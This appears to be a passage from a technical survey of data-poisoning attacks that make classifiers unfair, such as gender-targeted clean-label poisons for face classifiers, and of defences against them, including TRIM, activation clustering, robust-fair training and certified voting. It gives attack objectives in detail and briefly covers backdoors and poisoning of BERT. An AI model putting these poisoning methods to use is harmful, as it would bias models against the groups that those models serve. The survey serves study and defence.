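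The attacker must change the apparent gender without changing the apparent smile. If the image of a smiling man took on the features of an unsmiling woman, the poison would no longer strengthen the link between women and smiling. Both versions of the attack therefore minimise the sum of a measure of how far the poisons are from the other gender and the classifier's loss on the correct label, "smiling".

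### Matching whole groups or single images

The domain-level version compares the two groups as wholes. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how different two sets of points are. Its basic ingredient is a similarity score between two lists of features u and v:

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/γ)

The score is 1 if the two lists are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls. Zeng and colleagues compute the discrepancy as

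D = (average k within the attacked group) + (average k within the reference group) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

Suppose each image has one feature and γ is 1. Two men are at 0 and 1, and two women are at 2 and 3. The discrepancy is then about 1.17. Moving the men to 1 and 2 reduces it to 0.49, and moving them to 2 and 3 reduces it to zero. Putting both men at 2.5, the women's average, reduces it only to 0.13, because the discrepancy also depends on how spread out each group is. The attacker therefore can't eliminate the discrepancy by giving every poison the features of an average woman.

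With δ as the change to an image's pixels, the attacker solves

minimise D(δ) + α × average ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here f_θ is the whole classifier, ℓ is its loss, y is the correct label and α sets the weight of the second term. The limit ε keeps the change small. The attacker can drop the middle term of the discrepancy, since altering the men's photographs does not change how similar the women's photographs are to each other.

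The instance-level version works on one photograph at a time. The attacker trains an extra classifier, f_a, which predicts gender from the features that the victim's extractor computes. They then choose a reference photograph of a woman and reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two gender predictions. For predictions p and q, this is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the possible answers, and it is zero when the predictions agree. If f_a gives the man's photograph a 90 per cent chance of being male and the woman's a 10 per cent chance, the divergence is 1.76. Altering the man's photograph until f_a is evenly split reduces it to 0.51. The full objective is

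minimise KL(δ) + α × ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

This constrains the poison less, because its features only have to produce the right gender prediction, whereas in the domain-level version the attacker tries to match the overall distribution of women's features. In both versions, the attacker finds δ by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce the objective and brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it.

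### The experiments

Zeng and colleagues used face photographs from CelebA for all three attributes and from FairFace for age. Gender was the group attribute throughout. They sampled balanced subsets for training and testing, then poisoned 5 per cent of the training data. They attacked three models, LightCNN-9, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. For comparison, they also ran four attacks from Chang and colleagues' work on fair models. These attacks mostly select or relabel existing examples.

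The table gives the results for ResNet-18. The gap is the demographic parity gap, and accuracy is balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally.

| Task | Gap, clean | Gap, best earlier attack | Gap, domain-level | Gap, instance-level | Accuracy: clean, domain, instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness, CelebA | 0.016 | 0.096 | 0.526 | 0.268 | 76.1%, 64.8%, 70.4% |
| Smiling, CelebA | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.152 | 0.062 | 92.0%, 89.5%, 91.5% |
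| Age, CelebA | 0.051 | 0.083 | 0.427 | 0.474 | 80.0%, 69.4%, 68.6% |
| Age, FairFace | 0.052 | 0.096 | 0.289 | 0.312 | 75.0%, 72.5%, 73.3% |

On all three networks, both versions widened the gap more than any earlier attack, none of which produced a gap above 0.10. The domain-level version had a larger effect on attractiveness and smiling, while the instance-level version usually had a larger effect on age. VGG-19 was generally the hardest network to bias. On attractiveness, the domain-level attack produced a gap of 0.293 on VGG-19 and more than 0.5 on the other two networks.

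Smiling was much harder to attack than attractiveness. Zeng and colleagues chose these two attributes for contrast, because attractiveness is subjective while a smile is usually plain to see. A classifier has strong evidence about most smiles, so a modest bias towards one sex changes few of its predictions. But many faces are borderline for attractiveness, and the same bias can change the prediction for all of them.

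The attack also reduced the model's accuracy substantially. On ResNet-18, the domain-level version reduced accuracy on attractiveness by 11 percentage points and on age in CelebA by almost as much. Zeng and colleagues count lower accuracy as a success for the attacker, although they say the attack targets the model's fairness, not its overall performance. A developer who compared the retrained model with the old one would probably notice an 11-point drop. The attack on smiling would be easier to miss, because it widened the gap to 0.15 while reducing accuracy by only 2.5 points.

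### Who the attack harms

Zeng and colleagues report the size of each gap but not the error rates for men and women, so their results do not show how much worse the model became for the attacked group. In the invented count above, the men's figures are the same before and after the attack, with half of them smiling. The bias could come entirely from the model misclassifying unsmiling women as smiling.

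The largest gaps support the suspicion that the attack affected both sexes. On a balanced test set, a fair classifier calls about half of each sex attractive. If its answers changed for only one sex, the gap could reach only about 0.50, even if it stopped calling anyone of that sex attractive. The largest gap was 0.53. A higher rate of "yes" answers can help or harm a group, depending on the question. In the crime example, it harms the group.

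The equalized odds gap adds little because here it is usually twice the demographic parity gap. It does show that the attack made the differences in true and false positive rates favour the same sex. For the clean LightCNN attractiveness classifier, the figures imply differences of about 0.03 and 0.01 in opposite directions. After the attack, the classifier answered "yes" more often for one sex, both among people labelled attractive and among those labelled unattractive.

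### Damage larger than the explanation predicts

The counts of smiling men and women explain the direction of the bias better than its size. With 1,400 smiling and 1,000 unsmiling faces, women's features are evidence of a smile by 1.4 to 1. Such weak evidence should change the classification only in borderline cases. Suppose a classifier is 76 per cent accurate, as the clean ResNet-18 is on attractiveness, and its scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. Evidence of 1.4 to 1 would then produce a gap of about 0.07, while a gap of 0.53 would need evidence of about 13 to 1.

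The second term of the objective makes the result more surprising. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that correctly labelled images naturally produce small gradients, so they may not influence the model enough to outweigh the clean data. They design their poisons to produce larger gradients. Zeng and colleagues do roughly the opposite, because the second term reduces the classifier's loss on each poison, and an example with a low loss usually has a small gradient.

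Perhaps the altered images end up in an unusual part of feature space, where they move the final layer more than ordinary photographs of women would. Measuring their positions would help settle this. Replacing the poisons with the same number of unaltered photographs of smiling women would also show how much of the gap comes from the number of added images alone.

Jagielski and colleagues tested label flipping on UTKFace, with only the last layer retrained. Adding one mislabelled face for every two members of a cluster raised the error rate of the worst-hit clusters by about 9 percentage points. If smiling men are a quarter of the training set, poisoning 5 per cent of the set in the clean-label attack means one poison for every five smiling men. The clean-label attack appears to do more damage with fewer poisons, although correct labels normally make an attacker's job harder. The tasks and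 measures differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Problems in the reported figures

Several of the published numbers cannot be right. For example, the text gives a rise in LightCNN's equalized odds gap on attractiveness from 0.0392 to 0.3272 under the domain-level attack, but the results table gives 1.0160 for the gap after the attack. The table is probably correct, because the gap is 0.9008 in the later defence experiment, which uses twice as many poisons. The 0.3272 figure may come from an earlier draft.

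Two of the twelve instance-level results in the table are also probably copied from others by mistake. For LightCNN, the instance-level attack on age has the same two fairness gaps and the same accuracy on CelebA as on FairFace, to four decimal places. For VGG-19, the instance-level attack has identical figures for attractiveness and age on CelebA. Three measures are very unlikely to match this closely by chance.

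The clean results for smiling contain a smaller error. The reported demographic parity gap for VGG-19 is 0.0292, and the reported equalized odds gap is 0.0060. On a test set balanced by class, the equalized odds gap must be at least twice the demographic parity gap, so at least 0.0584. A misplaced digit in 0.0600 would explain the error.

A more serious problem is that extra poisons often weakened the attack. Zeng and colleagues doubled the number of poisons when they tested their defence, so the undefended models in that experiment can be compared with the earlier ones. With the domain-level attack, the demographic parity gap fell in ten of the twelve combinations of task and network. On ResNet-18, it fell from 0.526 to 0.440 for attractiveness and from 0.427 to 0.328 for age in CelebA. With the instance-level attack, it fell in four combinations and rose in eight, although two of the falls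 and two of the rises involve the suspect figures.

Random variation between training runs could explain some of these falls, but it's hard to tell because the tables give single values with no measure of variation. Still, ten falls out of twelve would be unusual if rises and falls were equally likely. If the bias came only from a growing surplus of images with women's features, more poisons should have widened the gap.

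The domain-level gaps are far above the clean ones on every network in both experiments, and two bad rows do not explain that, so these problems do not show that the attack fails. However, the exact sizes of the gaps and the comparison between the two versions deserve much less confidence.

### What the attacker has to know

The threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and its training settings, but the objectives don't use the learning rate or batch size. They use the feature extractor, the classifier's loss and a set of labelled faces. An attacker who knew which public network a company had built its classifier on could get the extractor, but would still have to guess the final layer or train a substitute.

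Like the easiest version of feature collision, the attack relies on a known, frozen feature extractor. Attacks on single images became much less effective without one. The main experiments do not use a different extractor or retrain every layer, so they do not show whether the bias would persist under either change.

Zeng and colleagues also did not run a sample-level attack for comparison. They considered it impractical because such attacks target individual test images and need access to them. An attacker could, however, use an existing method to make the model misclassify 20 photographs of smiling men, then measure the error on other smiling men. Without a test like this, the experiments show that a group-level attack can affect a group, but not that it spreads further than a sample-level attack with the same number of poisons.

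Zeng and colleagues' claim to novelty is also too broad. Jagielski and colleagues had already attacked demographic groups in face images without using the test data, in work that Zeng and colleagues do not cite. Those attacks all relied on flipped labels. Zeng and colleagues added a way to attack a group while keeping every label correct.

### Robust-fair training

Zeng and colleagues also propose a defence, robust-fair training. They describe it as a game between a "fairness adversary", which alters the training images to make the model as unfair as possible, and a "fairness booster", which trains the model to be fair anyway. The developer plays both sides:

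1. For each training image, find a small change η that makes the current model treat the groups more unequally.
2. Add the change to the image and keep the correct label.
3. Compute the average loss separately for each group, then average over the groups.
4. Update the model to reduce this loss, and repeat.

With C groups and Mⱼ images in group j, the developer solves

min_θ (1/C) Σⱼ (1/Mⱼ) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xⱼᵢ + ηⱼᵢ), yⱼᵢ)

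where each η maximises a fairness gap, subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε. The developer cannot use the ordinary gap in step 1. If a score of 0.60 means "yes", raising it to 0.61 changes neither the answer nor the gap, so the gradient is zero. Zeng and colleagues use the scores themselves in place of the yes-or-no answers, which gives a version of the gap that responds to small changes.

The developer needs a group label for every training image, but doesn't need to know which images are poisoned, or whether any are. Zeng and colleagues gave the defence the same limit ε as the attack, whereas a real developer would have to guess how large the attacker's changes were.

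Averaging by group helps when one group has few images, since it stops the larger group from dominating the loss. The training sets in these experiments were balanced before and after the poisoning, so the average over groups was the same as the ordinary average. The altered images must therefore be responsible for nearly all of the defence's effect on fairness.

In eleven of twelve cases, robust-fair training removed 55 to 70 per cent of the increase in the demographic parity gap caused by the domain-level attack with doubled poisons. For attractiveness on ResNet-18, it reduced the gap from 0.440 to 0.205, still more than twelve times the clean model's 0.016. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the defended models remain less fair than unattacked models. In the twelfth case, VGG-19 on smiling, the attack had little effect and the defended model had a smaller gap than the clean one.

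The defence was less consistent against the instance-level attack. It removed between 57 and 74 per cent of the increase in eight cases, but only 24 per cent for attractiveness on ResNet-18. For smiling, it removed 9 per cent on ResNet-18 and 6 per cent on LightCNN. The gap for smiling on VGG-19 again ended below its clean level.

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 defended cases. The two exceptions were LightCNN on FairFace, where the defence reduced accuracy from 72.5 to 66.5 per cent against the domain-level attack and from 71.5 to 68.5 per cent against the instance-level one. In six cases, the defended model was more accurate than the model had been before any attack. This is unexpected, because training on deliberately altered images usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

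Part of the improvement may come from retraining more of the network. In the formula for the attack, only the final layer is retrained, while the formula for the defence minimises over θ, the parameters of the whole network. If the experiments followed these formulas, the feature extractor could change in the defended models but not in the attacked ones. Retraining the extractor could be enough to separate the poisons from real photographs of women, as it was with single feature-collision poisons. Retraining every layer on the poisoned data without the fairness adversary would show how much the adversary contributes.

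Removing information about sex from the features would be a more direct way to block a cross-attribute attack, because the attacker could no longer move poisons between the sexes in feature space. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) tested a related idea on chest CT scans, but its attacker flipped the lung cancer labels of one sex, so the test didn't cover clean-label poisons. As the share of flipped labels grew, the equalized odds difference approached 1 with ordinary features but never exceeded 0.046 with features adjusted to hide demographic information. The approach depends on how the developer obtains those features, because the attack in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* puts demographic information back into them.

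### Later clean-label attacks on groups

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the face experiments. Cerreta and Costa cited them as related work in 2026, but their own attack does not change the training data. Clean-label attacks on whole groups of images have also remained rare. The subpopulation attack that Gupta and colleagues defined in 2024 flips labels, and *Adversarial Bias* leaves non-tabular data to future work.

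In *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) bias a classifier without changing any pixels or labels. A diffusion model generates images by turning random noise into pictures like those in its training data. In their scenario, one organisation trains a diffusion model on private data, and a second organisation uses it to generate synthetic data for training a classifier. The first organisation is the attacker and chooses which real records the diffusion model learns from.

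The attacker tries to choose records in which sex predicts the label as strongly as possible. Luo and colleagues measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable tells you about another. If half of the men and half of the women smile, knowing a person's sex does not help predict whether they smile, and the mutual information is zero. If the groups are equal in size and 75 per cent of the women and 25 per cent of the men smile, it is about 0.19 bits.

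The attacker starts with a random sample of clean records. They find the combination of sex and label, such as a smiling woman, that would raise the mutual information most. From the records with this combination, they add the one that best preserves the overall relationship between inputs and labels, which should protect the classifier's accuracy. They repeat these two steps until the dataset is full. The attack works because diffusion models tend to reproduce the proportions in their training data. Luo and colleagues report that the attack greatly reduced fairness and lowered accuracy by at most 5 per cent.

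This attacker needs neither the test data nor any knowledge of the victim's classifier, which is far less than Zeng and colleagues assume. But the attacker must control all the data used to train the generator, and the victim could find the imbalance by counting smiling men and women in the synthetic images. Counting would not expose the poisoned face datasets, where the imbalance exists only in feature space.

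Chen, Zhao and colleagues come closest to comparing sample-level and group-level methods. They start from gradient matching, which matches the direction of the poisons' gradient to the target's but not its size. To match both, they minimise the product of the usual direction term and the squared distance between the two gradients.

Their main targets are physical objects. They gave the attacker ten photographs of one car and tested the poisoned model on photographs from other angles. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned and ResNet-18 as the victim, the attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time with direction alone and 90 per cent with the new objective. On a smaller network, the new objective raised the success rate from 30 to 76 per cent.

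They then replaced the car with a species of bird. The attacker had 20 photographs of the species. The test used only the other photographs, and the table gives the success rates.

| Victim | Direction only | Direction and distance |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 14% | 51% |
| VGG11 | 47% | 62% |
| ResNet-18 | 60% | 71% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 37% | 65% |

The "direction only" column uses essentially the objective from *Witches' Brew*. Given 20 examples instead of one, it affected most unseen members of the group on ResNet-18. The label "sample-level" therefore reflects how researchers had used gradient matching more than a limit of the method. The attack also relied on weaker assumptions than in the face experiments. The attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its final parameters, and the victim trained every layer.

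A bird species is a much easier group to target than men or women, because its members look alike. Chen, Zhao and colleagues say their method suits groups with similar visual features. They do not report the success rate for the same birds on an unpoisoned model or the error rate for other species, so the attack may have affected birds in general. Running both objectives on smiling men, and measuring error rates separately for smiling women, would test whether either objective can single out a demographic group.

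## How defences fare against each kind of attack

A feature-collision poison has the label "dog" but lies among the fish in feature space. This mismatch makes the attack work, but it also helps the developer find the poison. A mislabelled member of a group is harder to spot, because it resembles the other members and many of them may have the same wrong label.

### Checking each example against its neighbours

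*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* proposes a simple filter that the developer runs before training:

1. Use a trained network to compute the features of every training example.
2. For each example, find the k others that are closest in feature space.
3. Drop the example if its label differs from the most common label among those neighbours.

Suppose 50 poisons labelled "frog" surround an airplane in feature space. If k is 20, a poison's nearest neighbours may all be other poisons, so the filter keeps it. If k is 200, at most 49 of the neighbours are poisons and most of the rest are real airplanes, so the filter drops it. In general, k should be more than twice the number of poisons. The developer does not know that number, but a k between one and two times the class size worked well in the tests. Much larger values removed too many clean images and lowered accuracy.

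The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons on CIFAR-10, along with 0.6 per cent of the clean images. It removed all 510 convex polytope poisons, along with 4.3 per cent of the clean images. No set of poisons in these tests fooled a defended model, although all of them had fooled an undefended one. A cruder filter, which drops the examples furthest from the centre of their class, found nearly all the convex polytope poisons but only half the feature-collision ones. Adversarial training stopped 98.6 per cent of the convex polytope attacks but lowered accuracy from about 94 to 85 per cent.

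The tests favoured the filter in two ways. First, the network that computed the features was trained on clean data, which a developer who trains from scratch on scraped images does not have. Second, both attacks place poisons near the target in feature space. According to the paper, the filter may work less well against attacks that do not. Gradient matching is one such attack, since its poisons only have to produce the right gradient.

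The filter also stopped fewer attacks when the target's class was less than about 70 per cent of the size of the others. Duplicating examples from that class until the classes were equal solved the problem. Developers can do this for classes because the data includes class labels, but they often have no labels for demographic groups.

### When poisons outnumber the group

Jagielski and colleagues did not test this filter against subpopulation attacks, but it would probably fail when poisons outnumber clean examples among a point's neighbours. Suppose a group has 100 clean examples labelled "benign", and the attacker adds 200 more members labelled "malicious". If k is 150 and the clean and poisoned examples are evenly mixed, each example has about 50 benign neighbours and 100 malicious ones. The filter would then keep the poisons and drop the group's clean examples.

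A larger k helps only if most of the examples around the group have its correct label. With k at 1,000, the neighbourhood contains the whole group and about 700 examples from outside it. The filter removes the poisons if more than 400 of those 700 are benign, and otherwise it still removes the real examples. Even without an attack, a large k can make the filter remove a small group of correctly labelled examples surrounded by another class, because most of their neighbours have a different label.

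### Removing examples that are hard to fit

TRIM, a defence against attacks on overall accuracy, uses the loss instead of the neighbours. The developer estimates the number of poisons, trains a model on all the data, discards that many examples with the highest loss, and trains again on the rest. They then rank all the examples again and repeat until the selection stops changing. SEVER works in a similar loop but uses gradients. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes examples whose gradients lie far along it.

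TRIM relies on the model fitting poisons badly, which it no longer does once the attack has succeeded. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrate this with a logistic regression on three groups of 20 points, adding 30 poisons to one group. As a rough illustration, suppose the model gives members of that group a 60 per cent chance of having the wrong label, since 30 of the 50 points do. The loss is then −ln 0.6 = 0.51 on a poison and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 on a real example. TRIM discards the real examples because their loss is higher, so the next model is trained only on the wrong label for this group. With 10 poisons instead of 30, the two losses would be 1.10 and 0.41, and TRIM would discard the poisons.

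The results on real faces were less clear-cut. Jagielski and colleagues report the target damage for four of the worst-hit UTKFace clusters at each poisoning rate, with only the last layer retrained. The table below gives the average over the four clusters, in percentage points.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

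TRIM's effect varied widely between clusters. At a rate of 2, it cut target damage from 48 to −2 per cent in one cluster, but in another the damage rose from 24 to 26 per cent. At a rate of 0.5, where the real examples outnumber the poisons, target damage in one cluster was still 12 per cent after TRIM. Whether real examples or poisons form the majority within the group therefore does not predict when TRIM will work on a real network.

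Jagielski and colleagues emphasise the failures, although on average both defences removed a fair amount of the damage. The test probably makes the defences look better than they are. Jagielski and colleagues gave them the exact number of poisons, which a real developer would not know. They also chose the clusters that the attack had damaged most without a defence, so some of the damage would probably have disappeared in any new training run. The rise from 24 to 26 per cent is weak evidence of harm, because it is about one face in a cluster of this size.

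TRIM did worse on film reviews. At a rate of 2, it did not reduce target damage when the victim retrained only the last layers of BERT, but reduced it by about 8 per cent when the victim retrained every layer.

### Looking for the trace of a trigger

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are defences against backdoors. Activation clustering sorts examples with the same label into clusters by their features and treats an unusual cluster as suspect. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which those features vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Both can work when the network has learned an internal signal for a trigger, because only the poisons have that signal. A label-flipped poison has no trigger and has the features of an ordinary member of the group, so it lacks the signal these defences rely on.

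Jagielski and colleagues tested both defences on the worst-hit cluster in each of two datasets, using a poisoning rate of 1 for the face dataset and 2 for the review dataset.

| Data and defence | Poisons found | Training data removed | Target damage, before and after | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2%, 18.8% | 3.8% |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2%, 29.0% | 1.5% |
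| Reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6%, 47.7% | 1.3% |
| Reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6%, 51.7% | 0.6% |

On the face images, activation clustering discarded about 1,800 images to remove all of the roughly 40 poisons. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining damage of 18.8 per cent to the loss of so much clean data. On the reviews, spectral signatures removed 15 per cent of the data but only 13.3 per cent of the poisons, slightly worse than removing reviews at random.

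### An impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners cannot be defended against subpopulation attacks. Their theorem applies to the majority learner described earlier, when it performs binary classification on data that falls into k separate subpopulations. They call such a learner "locally dependent" because it chooses each subpopulation's label using only the training labels inside that subpopulation.

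For any dataset of n examples, the theorem states that an attack with at most n/k poisons is enough to leave every such learner with less than an even chance of returning its original classifier. The proof has three steps:

1. The smallest subpopulation has at most n/k examples, because k groups cannot all be larger than the average.
2. The attacker adds a copy of every example in it with the label flipped.
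3. The learner now has the same evidence for both labels and cannot tell which examples were there first.

If 50,000 examples are divided into 100 subpopulations, the smallest has at most 500 examples. The attacker therefore needs at most 501 poisons to be sure of winning, about 1 per cent of the dataset, since 500 might only produce a tie. If the groups are unequal, the attacker may need far fewer. A smallest group that makes up 0.2 per cent of the population would contribute about 100 of the 50,000 examples, and almost certainly fewer than 200.

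The theorem covers only the smallest subpopulation, which may not be the one the attacker wants to harm. The same method would need about 5,000 poisoned samples against a group that makes up a tenth of the data. The theorem also relies heavily on the assumption that the learner's decisions about a group depend only on data from that group. A learner that could use other data might break the tie based on the "benign" label that similar groups all share.

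Earlier theoretical work found that nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models and some large linear models behave in roughly this local way, and conjectured that neural networks do too. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that real learners may not always behave this way, and no group's accuracy fell to zero in their experiments. They add that the theorem covers only defences that run without human input. People could detect an attack with a diverse and carefully labelled validation set, but they would need to know which groups to check.

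### Why defences can harm minorities

Poisoned examples and examples from small groups can both be hard for a model to learn. In *Like Oil and Water* (2025, first published in 2024), Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues examined what happens when developers use this difficulty to decide which examples to keep or repeat.

Models often do badly on groups that are rare in the training data, and a method called Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to correct this without group labels. The developer trains a first model, then repeats the training examples it gets wrong many times in the data for a second model. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds photographed against land or water, the smallest group is waterbirds on land. JTT repeated 94.6 per cent of that group, but also 98.5 per cent of the backdoor poisons.

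Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured the effect of repeating poisoned samples by comparing ordinary JTT with a version that never repeats them. The table gives attack success rates, measured for the subpopulation attack as the relative fall in accuracy on the targeted group.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary JTT | No poisons repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 31.4% | 0.8% |
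| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 97.7% | 0.3% |

JTT clearly made the backdoor and subpopulation attacks more successful. The evidence for gradient matching is much weaker, because the difference was one success in 15 attempts (five target images, three runs each). On CelebA, the subpopulation attack also removed nearly all of JTT's benefit to the developer once 2 per cent of the data was poisoned. With 1 per cent poisoned, JTT raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 45.0 to 77.9 per cent, while the attack's success rose from 0.1 to 14.1 per cent. With 2 per cent poisoned, accuracy on that group was only 48.2 per cent and the attack's success reached 46.8 per cent.

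Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a loss threshold cannot reliably separate poisoned examples from real minority examples. The attacker takes examples from the group that the model knows best and flips their labels. If the model is 95 per cent sure of the correct label, it gives the flipped label 5 per cent, for a loss of 3.0. A real minority example whose correct label gets 30 per cent has a loss of 1.2. If a method selects examples with losses above a threshold, any threshold low enough to select the minority example also selects the poisoned one. The proof requires the model's predictions to vary little within each group compared with the gap between the groups.

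EPIc defends against poisoning by repeatedly removing training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, but it removed poisons and the smallest group's images at similar rates. On a tenth of CelebA, accuracy on the worst-off group was 40.5 per cent with ordinary EPIc and 54.8 per cent when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues stopped it from removing minority examples. Overall accuracy was about 94 per cent in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the harm to that group.

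The 14-point loss is the largest measured for EPIc used on its own. On Waterbirds, the losses ranged from less than 1 point to about 7. On the whole of CelebA, the loss was about 2 points, well within the variation between runs. Small groups may suffer less when the dataset is large enough to contain many of their members, though the experiments do not establish this.

Accuracy losses were larger in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send model updates to a server that combines them. A server can protect against extreme updates by taking the median for each parameter instead of the average. Using the median reduced accuracy on the worst-off group by 24 percentage points and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Discarding the highest and lowest values before averaging reduced that group's accuracy by 46 points and overall accuracy by 11.

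Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then tried using EPIc to stop JTT from repeating suspected poisons. Keeping the backdoor's success rate below 1 per cent lowered accuracy on the worst-off group by more than 35 points. They suggest that a small, clean reference set with enough examples of every group might help a defence distinguish poisons from legitimate minority-group examples, but such a set is hard to collect. Robust-fair training avoids discarding any examples, but it needs a group label for every training image.

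### Guarantees for one prediction and for a group

The defences above might fail against a new attack. A certified defence instead guarantees that a particular prediction will stay the same unless the attacker adds more than a certain number of poisons, whatever those poisons look like.

Voting can guarantee that a prediction will withstand a certain number of poisoned samples. The developer uses a fixed rule to divide the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. Each added poisoned sample enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 150 classifiers vote "benign" and 100 vote "malicious". Each poisoned sample can turn at most one benign vote into a malicious one, which reduces the lead of 50 by 2. After 24 poisoned samples the lead is still at least 2, so the prediction is certified against 24 poisoned samples.

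For a sample-level attack, the developer needs only the certificate for the targeted prediction. If it covers up to 24 poisons, an attacker must add at least 25 to change that prediction. To assess a group, the developer has to look at the certificates of many members. If 80 of 100 test members have correct predictions certified against 10 poisons, those 80 will remain correct under any attack of that size. The other 20 may all change together, because the same poisons can affect every prediction.

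A model can have 95 per cent certified accuracy over the whole test set and still have no certified predictions for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the test inputs. The developer therefore needs to report certified accuracy for each group, which requires knowing the groups.

Group-level attacks can also use more poisons than a voting scheme can certify against. If 25,000 images are divided into 250 parts, with one classifier trained on each, the scheme can certify a prediction against at most 124 poisons, even when the vote is unanimous. The most damaging CIFAR-10 attack that Jagielski and colleagues report used 126. More parts would raise the limit, but each classifier would learn from fewer images. With 250 parts, a group of 126 images already supplies only about one image for every two parts, so the classifiers may well disagree about its members.

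Differential privacy also protects less as the number of poisoned examples grows. It adds randomness to training so that any single example has little effect on the result. In its strictest form, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a larger ε means weaker privacy. Changing m examples raises the limit to e^(mε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and a clean model has a 1 per cent chance of misclassifying a target. One poisoned example can raise this to at most 1.1 per cent, and ten to at most 2.7 per cent. With 100, the factor exceeds 22,000, so the limit is above 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. According to an online textbook from eCampusOntario, the protection also fades in subpopulation attacks that use many poisoned examples.

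### Giving biased participants less influence

Federated learning allows a different kind of defence, because the server can limit a participant's influence without inspecting their data. In *Fairis*, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) consider banks that train a shared credit model. One malicious bank tries to make the model unfair while keeping it accurate, so that accuracy checks will not expose the attack.

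Each bank k sends the server an update and a fairness score F_k. The score is the difference between two groups' true positive rates on the bank's own data, from 0 (equal) to 1. The server combines the updates with the weights

ω_k = (η − F_k) / Σⱼ (η − Fⱼ), where η > 1

Suppose three banks have scores of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22. With η = 1.01, the first bank's weight is 0.16/1.74, or about 0.09, compared with 0.33 under equal weighting. A larger η brings the weights closer together. Since η exceeds 1, no bank's weight reaches zero, so the people in every bank's data keep some influence on the model.

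A malicious bank with a small weight could still move the shared model a long way by sending an enormous update, so the server also limits the size of every update to C. The bank can then move the model by at most ω_k × C in one round, where ω_k is its weight. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this maximum shift falls as the bank's score rises, provided the other scores stay the same. An older rule, FairFed, instead compares each bank's score with the average. Under that rule, an attacker can keep its influence by matching the average, even if the average is unfair.

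In tests with three banks, a strong attack and η = 1.01, the attacker had less weight than under weighting by dataset size. Its weight fell from 0.395 to 0.005 on German credit data, from 0.210 to 0.048 on Taiwanese credit data, and from 0.303 to 0.183 on the Adult census data. A stealthier attacker, whose accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of normal, still had 41 to 54 per cent less weight on the Taiwanese data than under a control rule that ignores dataset size.

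Reducing the attacker's weight did not always make the honest banks' models much fairer. On the German data, their average gap in true positive rates fell only from 0.390 to 0.364, while under FairFed it was 0.333. On the Taiwanese data, the gap stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every rule. Trivedi and colleagues found that the defence does not contain the attacker when the honest banks are already unfair, because the attacker's score does not stand out. An honest bank with a high score also loses as much influence as a malicious bank with the same score.

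The proofs assume that every bank, including the attacker, reports its score honestly. An attacker who could send a false score of zero would receive the largest possible weight. Trivedi and colleagues leave this attack out of scope and say that preventing it would require proof that each bank calculated its score correctly.

Fairness scores can miss unfairness between groups even when they are reported honestly. Suppose one bank has 99 creditworthy male applicants and one creditworthy female applicant, and its model accepts all of them. A second bank has one creditworthy male applicant and 99 creditworthy female applicants, and its model rejects all of them. Each bank correctly reports a gap of zero between the acceptance rates for men and women, but together they accept 99 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women.
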